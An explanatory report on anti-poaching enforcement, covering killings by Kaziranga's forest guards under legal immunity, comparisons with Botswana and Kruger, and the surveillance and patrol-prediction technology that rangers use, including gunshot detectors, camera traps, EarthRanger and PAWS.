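The notification probably made guards readier to shoot, though the size of that effect can't be worked out from the figures. The state's forest minister, Pramila Rani Brahma, accepted that staff "definitely feels encouraged" by their special powers. But the steepest rise in deaths seems to have come in 2014, four years after the notification. University of Arizona's *Kaziranga National Park (KNP) and Tiger Reserve* cites the documentary's figure of 96 deaths in nine years. Subtracting the 50 in the last three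 years leaves 46 for the previous six, or roughly eight a year. Dutta points to a different cause, the insurgent groups that formed in the nearby Karbi hills around 2011. Their leaders were accused of rhino poaching in police complaints, and officers recovered AK-47 and AK-56 rifles, but Kashyap notes that the police had never arrested a member of a rebel group for rhino poaching. Assam also began replacing guards' old rifles with self-loading ones in 2014.

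Kashyap also found that poachers had shot dead only one person on the enforcement side in Kaziranga, a police constable in 2015. By most accounts the guards were worse armed than the gangs, so more guards would probably have died if most of the 50 deaths had come in two-sided gun battles. Ambushes could explain part of the imbalance, since guards know the ground and often have a tip-off. But under the UN Principles, an ambush is lawful only if the people walking into it pose an imminent threat to life.

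### Was there an order to shoot on sight?

Singh said there was no such order and asked how a democratic government could give one. He said that guards try to arrest poachers and return fire only when shot at, and that the BBC had confused immunity with a shoot-on-sight policy. *Number One With a Bullet* (Jacobsen, 2011) had already described the 2010 immunity change as a policy that allowed rangers to shoot on sight.

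The BBC's main evidence came from a guard named Advesh, who told Rowlatt that when guards saw poachers, or any people, at night, "we are ordered to shoot them". Singh replied that the film-makers had coached Advesh. Rowlatt also read from a report in which a former director wrote that any suspect "must obey or be killed". The BBC stood by its reporting and said ministers and senior officials had declined to take part.

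Guards did not shoot everyone they caught. Kashyap reports 411 arrests of suspected poachers over roughly the period in which guards killed 60, or about seven arrests for each death. The Sentinel's *Two Suspected Poachers Detained with Handmade Gun in Assam Wildlife Raid* (2026) reports that guards and police detained two suspects who had a handmade gun in June 2026. These arrests seem inconsistent with a literal order to kill all suspects. They don't contradict Advesh, however, who was talking about the night, and the arrest figures don't show how many people guards caught inside the park after dark.

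An assumption can also have much the same effect as an order. Singh told Kashyap that nobody except a forest guard had any business inside Kaziranga unless they were after a rhino. Guards who believe this would take a person's presence in the park as proof of poaching. Yet in the same year Singh told Sehgal that 38 villages lay inside the park and that their residents strongly supported its work.

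Indian officials treat an open order to shoot at sight as misconduct, or at least as an embarrassment. In February 2017 the acting director of Corbett, another tiger reserve, lost his post for reportedly giving one during an anti-poaching drive. The environment ministry responded more harshly to the BBC, calling its report "grossly erroneous" and recommending that Rowlatt be blacklisted. Vira notes in *Are India's 'shoot on sight' wildlife guards doing more harm than good?* that the authorities then banned the BBC from all of India's tiger reserves for five years. Brahma refused to consider withdrawing the notification and said that guards had never killed an innocent person.

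### Warnings

In December 2013 guards shot dead Gaonburha Kealing, a young man from a village beside the park who had severe learning difficulties. His family told the BBC that he had probably wandered across the boundary, which has few signs or fences, while looking for cattle. The park said he had not responded to a warning. Even if guards did call out, a warning is useful only to a person who can hear it, understand it and show that they have understood.

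Most encounters happen at night. Kashyap reports that poachers usually strike between 8 and 11 p.m., when much of the park is completely dark. Shouting a warning at an armed gang gives away the guard's position, and the UN Principles do not require a warning that would put officials at undue risk. The exception is sensible, but at night in tall grass a guard can invoke it for almost any shooting, and often the only surviving witnesses are the guard's colleagues.

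Officials now tend to mention the warning. India Today NE's *Assam: Armed poacher neutralised in Kaziranga*, about a killing in October 2025, reports that a patrol saw a suspicious light at 2:50 a.m., found a group of armed men and told them to stop and identify themselves. A killing that May is the clearest recent example of what the park describes as self-defence. According to the official account in The Week's *Poacher killed in encounter in Kaziranga National Park* (2025), police and forest staff went out in force because they had specific information about a possible attack on a guard camp. In India Today NE's *Assam: Armed poacher killed in Kaziranga gun battle*, officials say that the two sides fired for about half an hour and that the dead man was carrying an AK-56 with 11 live rounds. If this account is accurate, Principle 9 allowed the guards to shoot, but every detail came from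 the officials, who did not yet know the man's name.

### Identifying the dead

The park could not identify 37 of the 50 people killed in the three years to the end of 2016. Singh found this reassuring. He told Kashyap that nobody had claimed the bodies, and that relatives of innocent people would have filed cases.

The argument fails because relatives can't file a case about a killing they don't know about, and by Singh's own account many of the dead came from other states. Some families who lived closer did complain. Haren Doley, a 20-year-old student who sold carved wooden rhinos beside the highway, died near an anti-poaching camp in June 2014. The park recorded a rifle and three rounds of ammunition beside the body. His family learned of the death when they went to report him missing and police showed them photographs of dead poachers. They complained to two levels of the police and told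 Kashyap they had received no answer.

The park's list of poachers killed may also be incomplete. Another student, Sanjib Doley, went out in November 2016 and did not return. Four days later, Doley's family found the body in a hospital morgue, decomposing and with bullet wounds. Doley was not on the list, so either someone other than rangers fired the shots or the park's figure of 50 is too low, and no working inquiry has settled which.

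### Inquiries and prosecutions

Seven years after the notification, Singh, the park's director, told Kashyap that a magistrate "would have definitely" examined each shooting, but he did not know of a single adverse report. He was inferring that the inquiries had happened because the rules required them. All 50 killings may have been justified, but magistrates may also have relied on guards' statements because they had little other evidence. The park had told the state's high court in 2015 that its staff lacked basic procedures such as preserving a crime scene or collecting fingerprints and DNA.

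The same weakness protected poachers. According to an activist who used India's right-to-information law, courts had convicted none of the 243 people arrested for poaching between 2009 and 2013. A guard who expects a poacher to be out on bail within weeks has less reason to risk an arrest.

The impunity predates the notification. In the summer of 2010, just before the notification took effect, guards killed four people in one incident, including a minor named Rahul Kutum. Protests followed, and the police opened a case naming two forest officers, which was still possible at the time. Nobody acted on the case, and the police closed it in February 2012.

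Officials have taken action in one well-known shooting. In July 2016 a guard's pellets hit Akash Orang, a seven-year-old walking home from a shop outside the park, in both legs. Singh gave two versions. In Kashyap's article, a guard steering a stray rhino back into the park fired by accident, and in Sehgal's, a casual worker mistook the child for a rhino. The police arrested the guard immediately, and the department paid for treatment and gave the family 200,000 rupees. The immediate arrest is hard to reconcile with the notification, which requires the magistrate's finding first. Officials could apparently set aside the notification's protection when the victim was obviously a child and survived to describe the shooting.

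They could also investigate quickly. *Forest staff suspended for "unwarranted firing" on tiger in Kaziranga*, published by Udayavani, reports that a guard at one of the park's camps shot and killed a tiger during a conflict with people. Within days, a forest officer held an inquiry and found the firing unwarranted, and the park suspended the guard. Suspension is much less serious than a criminal charge, but Singh had never seen a similar adverse finding over the death of a person.

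### Killings in Assam since 2024

On 22 June 2024, forest guards shot dead two brothers, Samaruddin and Abdul Jalil, by a lake in the Laokhowa sanctuary. The Wire reports that the chief minister, Himanta Biswa Sarma, said a guard had fired in self-defence, while local police officers said anonymously that the brothers had come to fish illegally and that guards fired when the brothers tried to run away. Kaziranga's director, Sonali Ghosh, told India Today NE (2024) that intruders from a group of 20 attacked with sharp weapons when guards challenged them.

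Guards may legally shoot someone who is attacking them with a blade if they have no safer way to stop the attack, but under the UN Principles they may not shoot a fisherman for running away.

Sarma ordered an inquiry on the day of the killings. ThePrint reports that the district gave an additional district magistrate ten days to establish the facts, but more than two years later no outcome appears to be public. The surviving brother told The Observer Post, in *‘Countless Bullets in Their Bodies’*, that the police had refused to register a complaint or hand over the post-mortem report. The refusal to register a complaint is consistent with the notification, which bars police from opening a case until the government has accepted a finding against the guards.

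Indian law is stricter about killings by police than by forest guards. In 2014 the Supreme Court issued guidelines for "encounters", the Indian term for fatal shoot-outs with suspects. Police must register a case after each death, and officers from outside the station must investigate it. In May 2025 the court considered a claim that police in Assam had staged 80 encounters in eight months of 2021, and sent it to the state's human rights commission for an independent inquiry (Supreme Court of India, 2025). When a forest guard kills someone, the criminal investigation comes last instead of first.

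India replaced its criminal procedure code in July 2024, but the replacement keeps the rule on government approval and preserves orders made under the old code. The protection covers forest staff across the state, not only those guarding rhinos. In July 2026 guards in Raimona National Park, in western Assam, shot dead a 29-year-old they suspected of stealing timber. The forest officer in charge said the man's group had fired first (Hindustan Times' *Suspected timber poacher shot dead in gunfight with forest guards* (2026)). The family said guards had intercepted the man and opened fire, according to Assam Times' *Man Found Dead After Alleged Firing Inside Raimona National Park* (2026). Angry villagers then vandalised a forest office.

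Guards in Kaziranga kill far fewer people now than in 2014 and 2015, and rhino poaching is also much rarer. The Sentinel's *Kaziranga Records 1,000 Consecutive Days Without Rhino Poaching* (2026) dates that milestone to October 2026. The park therefore lost no rhinos to poachers in 2025, when its guards killed at least two people. Whether fear of the guards reduced poaching is a separate question from whether they had to kill those two people.

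### Botswana

Botswana's government was much more open about its intentions. In 2013 the environment minister, Tshekedi Khama, told a television crew that the country did not necessarily interrogate poachers and that those who came might not go home alive. His brother Ian, a former army commander, was president at the time. The policy never became law, so its limits were unclear even to people who supported it.

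Most of the people killed by Botswana's forces came from neighboring countries. By one widely repeated count, the forces killed about 30 Namibians and more than 20 Zimbabweans over two decades. In 2018 a new president, Mokgweetsi Masisi, withdrew military weapons from the civilian wildlife department, which left armed anti-poaching work to the army.

On the night of 5 November 2020, Botswana soldiers shot dead three Namibian brothers, Tommy, Martin and Wamunyima Nchindo, and their cousin Sinvula Munyeme on the Chobe River, which forms part of the border between the two countries. The army described them as poachers. Their families said that they were unarmed and had gone fishing, as people on both banks do. The killings caused protests in Namibia. The two governments investigated jointly and gave the report to their presidents, but did not make it public. After an inquest, a magistrate in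 Botswana cleared the soldiers of criminal blame. The families rejected the result.

There were inquiries, one of them before a court, which is more than most of the families around Kaziranga got. But the joint report stayed secret, and the inquest was held in the country whose soldiers had fired. Relatives in Namibia had little chance to test the soldiers' account, and nobody else who was on the river that night survived to contradict it.

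### The missing count in Kruger

South Africa has no shoot-on-sight policy, and its rangers do not have the form of immunity that Assam's do. Rangers usually justify a shooting as self-defence. The law on arrests also allows deadly force against a suspect who poses a threat of serious violence, or who is suspected of a crime involving serious bodily harm and cannot be arrested any other way, then or later. Killing a rhino does not meet that test, although pointing a rifle at a ranger would. The police investigate deaths and may treat them as possible murders, and they do not need the government's permission to do so.

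On paper, this is close to the UN standard. It is hard to say how well it works, because SANParks does not publish the number of suspected poachers its rangers and their partners have killed in Kruger. Lunstrum's disputed figure is more than 300 killed in the five years to 2013. Joaquim Chissano, a former president of Mozambique, said in 2015 that South African forces had killed 476 Mozambicans since 2010. The two figures cover different but overlapping years, and Chissano's leaves out South Africans, so nobody can add them or use one to check the other.

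Even the lower figure is far above Kaziranga's 50 in three years, though Kruger is more than twenty times larger and had many more armed incursions. With a count of the deaths, researchers could see how often the police had to investigate and work out what share ended in an inquest, a charge or a conviction. A high count would not prove that rangers acted unlawfully, since many of the poachers carried guns. South African officials already publish the number of rhinos that poachers kill in Kruger each year.

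## Drones, cameras, acoustic sensors and command software

Rangers now often learn from a sensor that someone may be inside a protected area. The sensor records heat, light or sound, and software (or a person watching a screen) sorts the recording into a category such as tiger, person or gunshot. If the category matters, an alert goes to a control room or a ranger's phone, and someone decides whether to send a patrol. The patrol is usually the slow part. An alert from a place that takes half a day to reach comes too late to catch anyone, though it may help a manager plan next month's patrols.

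### Thermal drones

A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that warm objects give off, so at night a person or a large animal appears as a bright shape against cooler ground. Rangers in Kenya's Maasai Mara National Reserve fly three Chinese-made drones, one of them thermal, according to Xinhua's *Drones, cameras sharpen wildlife protection in Kenya's Maasai Mara* (2026). The reserve makes little use of AI so far, so a ranger watches the live video and identifies people and animals by eye. If suspected poachers run, the drone follows them and the ranger passes their position to a team on the ground. Rangers also use the drones to steer elephants away from villages and to look for animals in thick bush. One senior ranger found a rhino that nobody had seen for years.

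Thermal sensors struggle in hot environments, according to *A Distributed Microphone Network for Real-Time Gunshot Detection and Localization* (Wang, Mukhopadhyay and Alouini, 2026), which compares the sensors available for anti-poaching work. Leaves also hide a warm body from a drone overhead, and most small drones can fly for less than an hour. Drones are therefore much better at following up a tip than at searching a park the size of Kruger. Even when a drone finds someone, its operator may be unable to tell a rifle from a bundle of firewood.

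### Camera traps

A camera trap is a camera, fixed beside a trail, that photographs anything warm that moves in front of it. Biologists have used them for decades to count animals. Older models store their pictures on a memory card that someone may not collect for weeks, and sunlit grass moving in the wind can fill the card with empty frames.

TrailGuard AI, a camera developed by the American non-profit RESOLVE, sorts its pictures on board. It is about the size of a very large marker pen and sits up to three metres above the ground. When its software recognises a likely tiger, the camera sends the picture to a server, which forwards it to a ranger by email or the messaging app Telegram. The Wildlife Society's *AI cameras can reduce human wildlife conflict in India* reports that this took 30 to 45 seconds in the forest corridor between the Kanha and Pench tiger reserves in central India. The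 camera saves battery by discarding false positives before transmitting, according to RESOLVE's *A new publication features TrailGuard AI camera-alert system*.

The same camera can detect people, since tigers and poachers use the same trails. *Researchers reveal novel AI-based camera alert system to promote coexistence* (2023) describes a camouflaged unit in Dudhwa Tiger Reserve, in northern India, that sent several live alerts about poachers who never noticed it.

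Jeremy Dertien and colleagues, who ran the Indian trial, write in an abstract reproduced by WILDLABS (2023) that the software detects "tigers and poachers". Software can recognise a human figure and perhaps a gun, but it can't determine whether the person has a permit or what they came to do. "Poacher" may usually be a good guess deep inside a strict reserve at night, but it will often be wrong on a path near a village, where the camera will send rangers pictures of people collecting firewood, as happened to women in India's Corbett reserve.

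A ranger who receives a photograph of a deer labelled as a person can see the mistake at a glance and ignore it, so a camera can make quite a few errors and still be useful. The main limits are that each camera covers only a few metres of one trail, and that hunters who find a camera can steal it or walk around it.

### Long-range cameras and radar

The Indian state of Rajasthan is installing cameras that cover a much larger area. Each has a thermal and an optical sensor, rotates 360 degrees and can capture activity up to eight kilometres away, officials told The Pioneer (*Rajasthan to use AI surveillance system in wildlife sanctuaries*, 2026). The software identifies species, vehicles and other objects, and recognises individual tigers by their stripes. It alerts forest officers on their phones when a tiger heads for a village or when it detects suspicious activity related to poaching.

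In the first phase, the state put 56 of these systems and five drones into five protected areas, including 12 systems in Ranthambore Tiger Reserve and 16 each in the Sariska and Mukundra Hills reserves. In June 2026 it was adding 15 more in another five areas and expected to finish within three months. The state's information technology department and the company RajCOMP Info Services are funding and carrying out the project, so the forest department depends on them for its surveillance system.

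A camera with a clear view for eight kilometres in every direction would cover about 200 square kilometres. Hills and trees greatly reduce this, but a camera on high ground may still cover fields and houses outside the reserve. "Suspicious activity" is a much vaguer category than "tiger". Software can match a tiger's stripes against a library of photographs, but someone has to decide in advance which human behaviour should set off an alert, perhaps a vehicle stopping after dark or a person walking off the road.

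Radar sends out radio waves and measures the reflections. It can detect movement over long distances in the dark and estimate its speed, but it is poor at identifying what is moving, so operators usually pair it with a camera that they point at whatever the radar detects. Kruger has had such a unit, called Meerkat. Wang and colleagues describe radar as expensive, sensitive to rain and foliage, and lacking stealth because it transmits.

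They also list seismic sensors that pick up footsteps, magnetic sensors that detect vehicles or weapons at very short range, and motion sensors that detect tampering with a fence. Collared animals can in theory warn of intruders, because a herd that suddenly bolts may have met people, but the collars are difficult to fit and keep powered.

### Number-plate readers

A number-plate reader photographs each passing vehicle, converts the plate into text and stores it with the time and place. The system can compare the plate with a list of vehicles that police or park staff have flagged. Ngwenya describes such a system in the control room of the Black Mambas, a private anti-poaching unit that patrols 20,000 hectares next to Kruger, where software logs every vehicle that crosses the perimeter. At one of Kruger's own gates, the conservation researcher Ashwell Glasson explained that if police had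 linked a car to an earlier crime, it would show up in the system.

A plate reader can misread a muddy plate or record a false one, and a correct reading identifies the vehicle rather than the driver. It also can't detect a poacher who walks across the border from Mozambique. But syndicates need vehicles to deliver hunters and collect horn, and a car that was near three different killings gives investigators a good lead.

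To provide that lead, a plate reader has to keep every record, including those of journeys that looked innocent at the time. A gunshot recorder, by contrast, can discard the hours when nothing happens. Nearly all the drivers in the plate reader's database will be tourists, staff, and people who live nearby.

Some of the cameras around Kruger face public roads. Near the park's Orpen Gate, Ngwenya found poles with cameras pointing along the highway and to both sides of it, and a trail camera aimed at a highway underpass outside the fence. One resident told Schramski and colleagues that cameras near a local college had logged her truck twice. She said she now wondered whether driving to a meeting about land rights would get her plate flagged. The researchers report no case of this happening.

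### Listening for gunshots

Acoustic recorders pick up sound from every direction, in the dark and through dense leaves, and are cheap enough to place in large numbers. A gunshot is more direct evidence of hunting than a person on a path, but its sound is short and simple and resembles many other noises in a forest.

Researchers in Belize have published unusually full results for a two-stage system for detecting gunshots. *Deploying Acoustic Detection Algorithms on Low-Cost, Open-Source Acoustic Sensors for Environmental Monitoring* (Prince et al., 2019) describes the first stage. A small recorder called AudioMoth analyses sound in windows of about four seconds. A shotgun blast starts as a loud impulse, decays, and ends in a fading tail. The software measures loudness at three frequencies and estimates the most likely sequence of states in each window. If the sequence includes an impulse,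 a decay and a tail, in that order, the recorder saves the clip.

The gunshot detector caught 84% of the shots that the team fired within 500 metres. Beyond that distance, hills and foliage made the results much less consistent. The detector produced 240 false positives on 2,970 clips of background noise, a rate of 8%, or roughly 145 false recordings an hour. Insects right beside the microphone and loud human speech both set it off, so it also stores fragments of conversation. Prince and colleagues considered the false-positive rate far too high for live alerts but acceptable for a recorder whose clips somebody will sort later.

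The second stage is a neural network. Katsis, Hill and colleagues (*Automated detection of gunshots in tropical forests using convolutional neural networks*, 2022) trained it to tell gunshots from background noise in spectrograms, which are pictures of a sound's frequencies over time. They set the alarm threshold low enough to catch 95% of the gunshots in their validation clips. Together, the two stages should catch about 80% of shots within 500 metres (0.84 × 0.95).

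In the validation clips, 85% of the network's alarms were real gunshots. Katsis and colleagues then ran it on a month of recordings from a nature reserve more than 60 kilometres away. The recorders there had saved 168,959 clips, and the network raised an alarm for 35 of them. When the researchers listened to all 35, they found 20 gunshots, so 57% of the alarms were real. (Nobody could listen to the other 168,924 clips, so the 80% detection rate is an assumption carried over from the earlier tests.)

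The researchers had expected precision to drop because gunshots were much rarer in the new recordings. Background sounds made up about 96% of the validation clips but about 99.99% of the clips from the reserve, so the network had many more chances to raise a false alarm for each real gunshot. A precision of 57% is still very good by the standards of the field. Katsis and colleagues cite an earlier method from Central Africa with a precision as low as 0.0003, or three real gunshots in every 10,000 alarms.

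The same problem makes newer results hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues built units with six microphones each that detect gunshots and work out where they came from. In their test, the system recognised 113 of 138 gunshots and raised false alarms for 17 of 140 other sounds, so 87% of its alarms were real. But about half of the test sounds were gunshots. In a forest, the share of loud sounds that are gunshots is probably below one in a thousand. Even at one in a thousand, the same error rates would make fewer than 1% of the alarms real.

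The system located sounds to within about 6.5 metres over 2.5 hectares and within 15 metres over almost 5 hectares. This is accurate enough to direct a patrol, but 5 hectares is a tiny part of a reserve. The sounds were also recordings played through a loudspeaker, and tests with live gunfire are still to come.

Chainsaws should be easier to detect than gunshots because they run for minutes at a time. *Economic pressures of Covid‐19 lockdowns result in increased timber extraction*, a study from Ecuador's Pacific forest, found audio recorders useful for monitoring chainsaws. The recorders picked up few gunshots, but they ran only by day and for ten minutes at a time, and illegal hunting often happens at night.

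### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a park has 50 recorders and software cuts their sound into four-second clips. Each recorder produces 21,600 clips a day, so the whole network produces 1,080,000. Even if the software wrongly reports a gunshot in only 0.01% of the clips that contain none, it will raise about 108 false alarms a day.

Now suppose that poachers fire five shots near the recorders that day and that the software catches 90% of them, or 4.5 on average. The share of alarms that rangers can trust is:

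real shots caught ÷ (real shots caught + false alarms) = 4.5 ÷ (4.5 + 108) = 4%

Rangers who responded to every alarm would find nothing 24 times out of 25. The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions. The last row uses the error rates of the Belize recorder without its second stage.

| Assumptions for 50 recorders | False alarms a day | Shots caught a day | Alarms that are real |
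|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% false positives, 5 shots a day, 90% caught | 108 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 0.001% false positives, 5 shots a day, 90% caught | 10.8 | 4.5 | 29% |
| 0.01% false positives, 1 shot every 4 days, 90% caught | 108 | 0.2 | 0.2% |
| 8% false positives, 5 shots a day, 84% caught | 86,400 | 4.2 | 0.005% |

The Belize network had almost the same false-positive rate as the first row, with 15 false alarms in about 169,000 clips, yet more than half of its alarms were real because the recorders had already discarded most of the sound. Recorders running around the clock at five locations for a month would pick up to 3.2 million clips' worth of sound, and 15 false alarms out of 3.2 million is about 0.0005%. The true rate is somewhat higher because a recorder that saved 100 clips in an hour switched off until the next hour. A network therefore needs a false-positive rate of a few in a million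 for about half of its alarms to be real, even where shots are fairly common.

Gunshots are much rarer in many places. *Early detection of human impacts using acoustic monitoring* (Wrege, Bambi and colleagues, 2024) describes a network of 50 recorders covering 1,250 square kilometres in and around Nouabalé-Ndoki National Park, in the Republic of Congo. The network recorded 319 gunshots in almost three and a half years, or about one every four days, as in the third row of the table. Many came in bursts, so the researchers counted only 86 separate shooting events.

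More recently, the same project recorded no gunshots in 36,156 hours of sound collected between August 2025 and April 2026, according to WCS Congo's *36,156 hours spent listening to the forest without a single gunshot*. A detector with a false-positive rate of 0.01% would still have raised more than 3,000 false alarms over those hours.

The Congo project avoids the problem by not sending live alerts. In the period Wrege and colleagues studied, staff collected the recordings about every four months, and people checked every gunshot the software reported. The results help managers decide where to patrol. They also show that elephants become more active at night where they perceive a risk from people.

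Katsis and colleagues recommend much the same for Belize. There are too few rangers there, and the forest is too rugged, for anyone to reach a gunshot in time, and patrols need careful planning anyway. They also worry that rangers or poachers could be hurt if alerts send rangers after poachers. As a warning, they cite Chicago, where fewer than 10% of alerts from the police's gunshot detection system matched a likely gunshot. Officers there responded more than 37,000 times in a year to places where they found no evidence of gun crime, though some of those alerts may have been real shots that left no trace.

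Comparing detections from several recorders could reduce false alarms. Naveen Dhar and collaborators at Cornell University are designing a network in which a recorder that picks up a probable gunshot notifies a central hub. The hub checks whether other recorders also picked it up, and alerts rangers only if it classifies the sound as a real shot. The Acoustical Society of America's *Neural network helps detect gunshots from illegal rainforest poaching* (2025) says the team had not yet tested the system in the field. A branch cracking near one microphone would no longer count as a gunshot, but the recorders would have to be fairly close together. Those in the Congo network are about 5.5 kilometres apart, and recorders in tropical forest pick up gunshots from about one kilometre away at most, so two recorders in that network would rarely pick up the same shot.

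### EarthRanger, SMART and CMORE

Parks can combine the data from all these sources on a command platform such as Kruger's CMORE. SMART and EarthRanger are two others.

SMART, the Spatial Monitoring and Reporting Tool, is free software that a group of conservation organisations developed for recording patrols. Rangers carry a phone or handheld device that logs their route, and they enter what they find, such as snares, carcasses, camps and arrests. Managers can then see which areas patrols have covered and where problems recur. The records are biased because rangers go where they expect to find poachers, and poachers avoid the routes that rangers use. An area with no recorded poaching may be safe, or it may not have been searched. This bias is important for software that uses patrol records to predict poaching.

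EarthRanger, which is also free to parks, began as a live map. It combines positions from animals' GPS collars, rangers' radios, vehicles and aircraft with patrol logs and sensor alerts, and keeps the history. An add-on called Ecoscope turns that history into charts and maps that show, for example, where incidents cluster. Xinhua reports that the Maasai Mara introduced EarthRanger in 2024, and that staff can see where each recorded animal was last observed and where the patrol vehicles are now.

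Much of this has nothing to do with poachers. Geographical's *The free technology platform transforming conservation worldwide* (2026) describes the platform's use with collared elephants around Samburu, in northern Kenya. Poachers kill fewer elephants there now than in 2012, and the elephants' survival increasingly depends on keeping open the routes between areas of habitat. Records of where elephants walk help people protect those routes from new buildings and fences.

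CMORE differs from SMART and EarthRanger mainly in who shares it. Those two usually belong to the organisation that runs the park, which decides who gets an account. Rangers, police and soldiers all use CMORE, which makes sense in Kruger because they work on the same cases. But sharing the system also means that information a ranger collects for conservation can reach people whose job is border control or general policing.

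Outsiders can't tell exactly who sees which surveillance data. Ngwenya used South Africa's access-to-information law to ask four public bodies who controls the data and who has access to it. None had released any records by the time the article appeared. SANParks said separately that its information on surveillance technology was highly confidential. It has a reason to keep camera positions from poachers, but a list of the agencies with access to the data would be of little help to them.

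### How a map of animals becomes a record of people

Every entry on these platforms has a time and a place, so investigators can connect entries that were collected for different purposes. Suppose a plate reader logs a van at six in the evening, a trail camera two kilometres away photographs three people at nine, and a patrol records an arrest at midnight. An investigator can link all three in minutes and then look up every other time the van passed a camera. This helps to catch rhino poachers, but the platform also keeps a record of where people went when they were only visiting relatives, and an investigator can search that record just as easily.

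Schramski and colleagues warn that EarthRanger could become a permanent system for tracking people if parks gave police broad access without legal limits. They say Ecoscope could be used similarly if someone fed it data from phones, vehicles or cameras. The worry is reasonable because Uganda's authorities use both tools and its government has a history of suppressing dissent. But the three reporters don't document a case in which Uganda used either tool this way.

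Radios and vehicle trackers also show supervisors where each patrol is on the map. This can save the life of a ranger who needs help, and it makes patrols harder to fake. The same map would help a corrupt insider, like the Kruger ranger convicted of killing a rhino, and that risk grows with each person who has an account.

### Kruger's aerial survey

The largest of the 2026 projects is an ecological survey, not an anti-poaching system. SAnews' *Kruger National Park embarks on ecological aerial survey using UAVs and AI* (2026) reports that in October, SANParks and the South African company Veriphy began photographing a million hectares of southern Kruger from drones. They expect to take 50 to 60 million images, and by late November they had covered nearly 600,000 hectares in more than 800 flights. Software will identify and count more than 50 species and help build a "digital twin", a detailed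 model of the landscape that researchers can compare with later surveys. Carnie's *Drones, cameras, action!* (2026) also describes the project as a record of animals, trees and other ecological features.

The survey replaces people counting animals from a helicopter or small plane, and it should give better numbers while disturbing the animals less. It can't direct a patrol to a poacher, because the analysis comes well after the flight. But SANParks says the images will capture every square metre, which presumably includes any footpaths and camps. Searching the archive for signs of people would require different software but no new flights. That would be function creep, the spread of a tool from its stated purpose to others, though there is no sign of it here so far. A more immediate concern is that an image archive showing where rhinos live would be valuable to poachers.

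### What is automatic and what people decide

The early steps are now largely automatic in parks that have the equipment. A TrailGuard camera takes, classifies and sends pictures automatically. Plate readers check vehicles against a list, Rajasthan's system sends alerts to phones, and EarthRanger shows collars and vehicles on a map. In the Maasai Mara, which is less automated, a person watches the drone's video and decides what it shows.

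In all of these deployments, a ranger or controller decides whether to send a patrol, and the patrol decides whether to stop, search or arrest someone and whether to shoot. Because people make these decisions and none of the systems carries a weapon, the systems are not fully autonomous, although a TrailGuard camera selects by itself which pictures a ranger will see.

People also make important decisions long before an alert, when they choose the alarm threshold, the vehicles on a watch list or the behaviour that counts as suspicious. Katsis and colleagues accepted more false alarms to miss fewer gunshots, which was sensible because a researcher would listen to each clip afterwards. If a park used the same threshold to send out patrols without that check, armed rangers would regularly go looking for a gunman when the sound was a branch snapping.

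The label on an alert can matter as much as the alert itself. Kaziranga's director assumed that any intruder was after a rhino. A guard who shares that assumption and gets a night-time alert saying "poacher" will set out expecting an armed criminal, although the camera detected only a person. The guard still decides whether to shoot, but has only a few seconds to do so, in the dark, after an alert that seemed to confirm the guard's assumption.

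## Software that predicts poaching and plans patrols

Predictive patrol software helps managers decide where to send rangers before drones, cameras or gunshot detectors pick up anyone in a park. It uses past patrol records to estimate the risk of poaching in each part of the park, and it proposes patrol routes. The best-documented example is PAWS, the Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security, which the computer scientist Milind Tambe and many collaborators have developed since the early 2010s. PAWS mainly predicts where rangers will find snares, which can stay hidden in the undergrowth for months.

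### What goes into the model

In *Stay Ahead of Poachers*, Xu, Gholami and colleagues (2019) give the fullest account of how PAWS works. They divide a park into cells of one square kilometre and time into periods of about three months. For each cell, the software has data such as slope, forest cover, animal density, and distance from rivers, roads, villages and patrol posts. It also has the number of kilometres that rangers patrolled there in the previous period, because a recent patrol may have scared poachers off. Finally, it has patrol results from SMART, which show whether rangers found snares, cartridges, firearms or dead animals in that cell in that period.

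The researchers train the model on three years of records and test its predictions on the fourth. Some parks have up to 18 years of records, but the older records are less useful because staffing, prices and the landscape change.

Rangers rarely find poaching. They had found it in 14.3% of the records from Murchison Falls National Park and 4.7% of those from Queen Elizabeth National Park, both in Uganda. In Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia, the share was only 0.36%, or about 1 in 280, and in the dry season it was 1 in 400. Xu and colleagues' summary gives the imbalance as up to 1 in 200, which understates it. Srepok had 72 rangers for 4,300 square kilometres, and they travelled by motorbike, which makes it easy to miss a wire snare in the grass.

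In Srepok, a program that always predicted "no poaching" would be right more than 99% of the time but useless, so the researchers trained their model on samples that left out many of the records that showed no poaching.

### Why an empty record may be wrong

If rangers find a snare in a cell, somebody has certainly poached there. Finding nothing is less conclusive because the rangers may have walked past snares, which is more likely the less thoroughly they searched.

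Suppose a cell has a 50% chance of containing snares. If it does, a short patrol has a 20% chance of finding one and a thorough patrol has a 90% chance. After a patrol that finds nothing, the chance that the cell still contains snares is:

- after a short patrol: (0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5) = 44%
- after a thorough patrol: (0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) = 9%

The short patrol hardly changed the estimate, but a simple model would treat both records as equally good evidence that the cell is safe.

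PAWS deals with this by training up to 20 versions of the model on different subsets of the records. Each version keeps every find, however short the patrol, but leaves out the empty records from cells where patrol effort fell below a threshold that rises from one version to the next. The software then combines the versions, giving more weight to those that predict well on records the researchers held back.

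Xu and colleagues measure accuracy with AUC, the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen record with a find than to a randomly chosen record without one. Guessing scores 0.5. Filtering by effort raised AUC by 0.10 on average. Their preferred version scored about 0.70 in Murchison Falls, 0.72 in Queen Elizabeth and 0.78 in Srepok, which is useful but far from precise.

That version uses Gaussian processes, a statistical method that predicts the risk in a cell from the records of similar cells and gives a variance for each prediction. The variance is larger where there are fewer similar records. In Murchison Falls it was highest in the southeast, where rangers had seldom patrolled because there were few large mammals and few patrol posts.

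Simpler methods can also estimate uncertainty, but the estimate may not be informative. When the researchers used a collection of decision trees, the uncertainty rose and fell almost exactly with the predicted risk (a correlation of 0.98), so a manager would have learned little from the uncertainty map that was not already on the risk map.

### From a risk map to a route

The planning program gives each cell a score that depends on how much rangers would patrol it:

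score = g − β × g × ν

Here g is the predicted chance that rangers will find poaching, ν is the uncertainty on a scale from 0 to 1, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that the user chooses. Suppose one cell has a predicted chance of 0.30 and an uncertainty of 0.2, and another has 0.35 and 0.9. The program ranks the second cell higher when β is 0, but strongly favours the first when β is 1, because the scores are then 0.24 and 0.035.

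The program then looks for the set of routes with the highest total score. Each route must start and finish at a patrol post and fit within the time available. Rangers can search a cell more thoroughly by staying longer or coming back, but the predicted chance of finding something eventually levels off, after which their time is better spent elsewhere.

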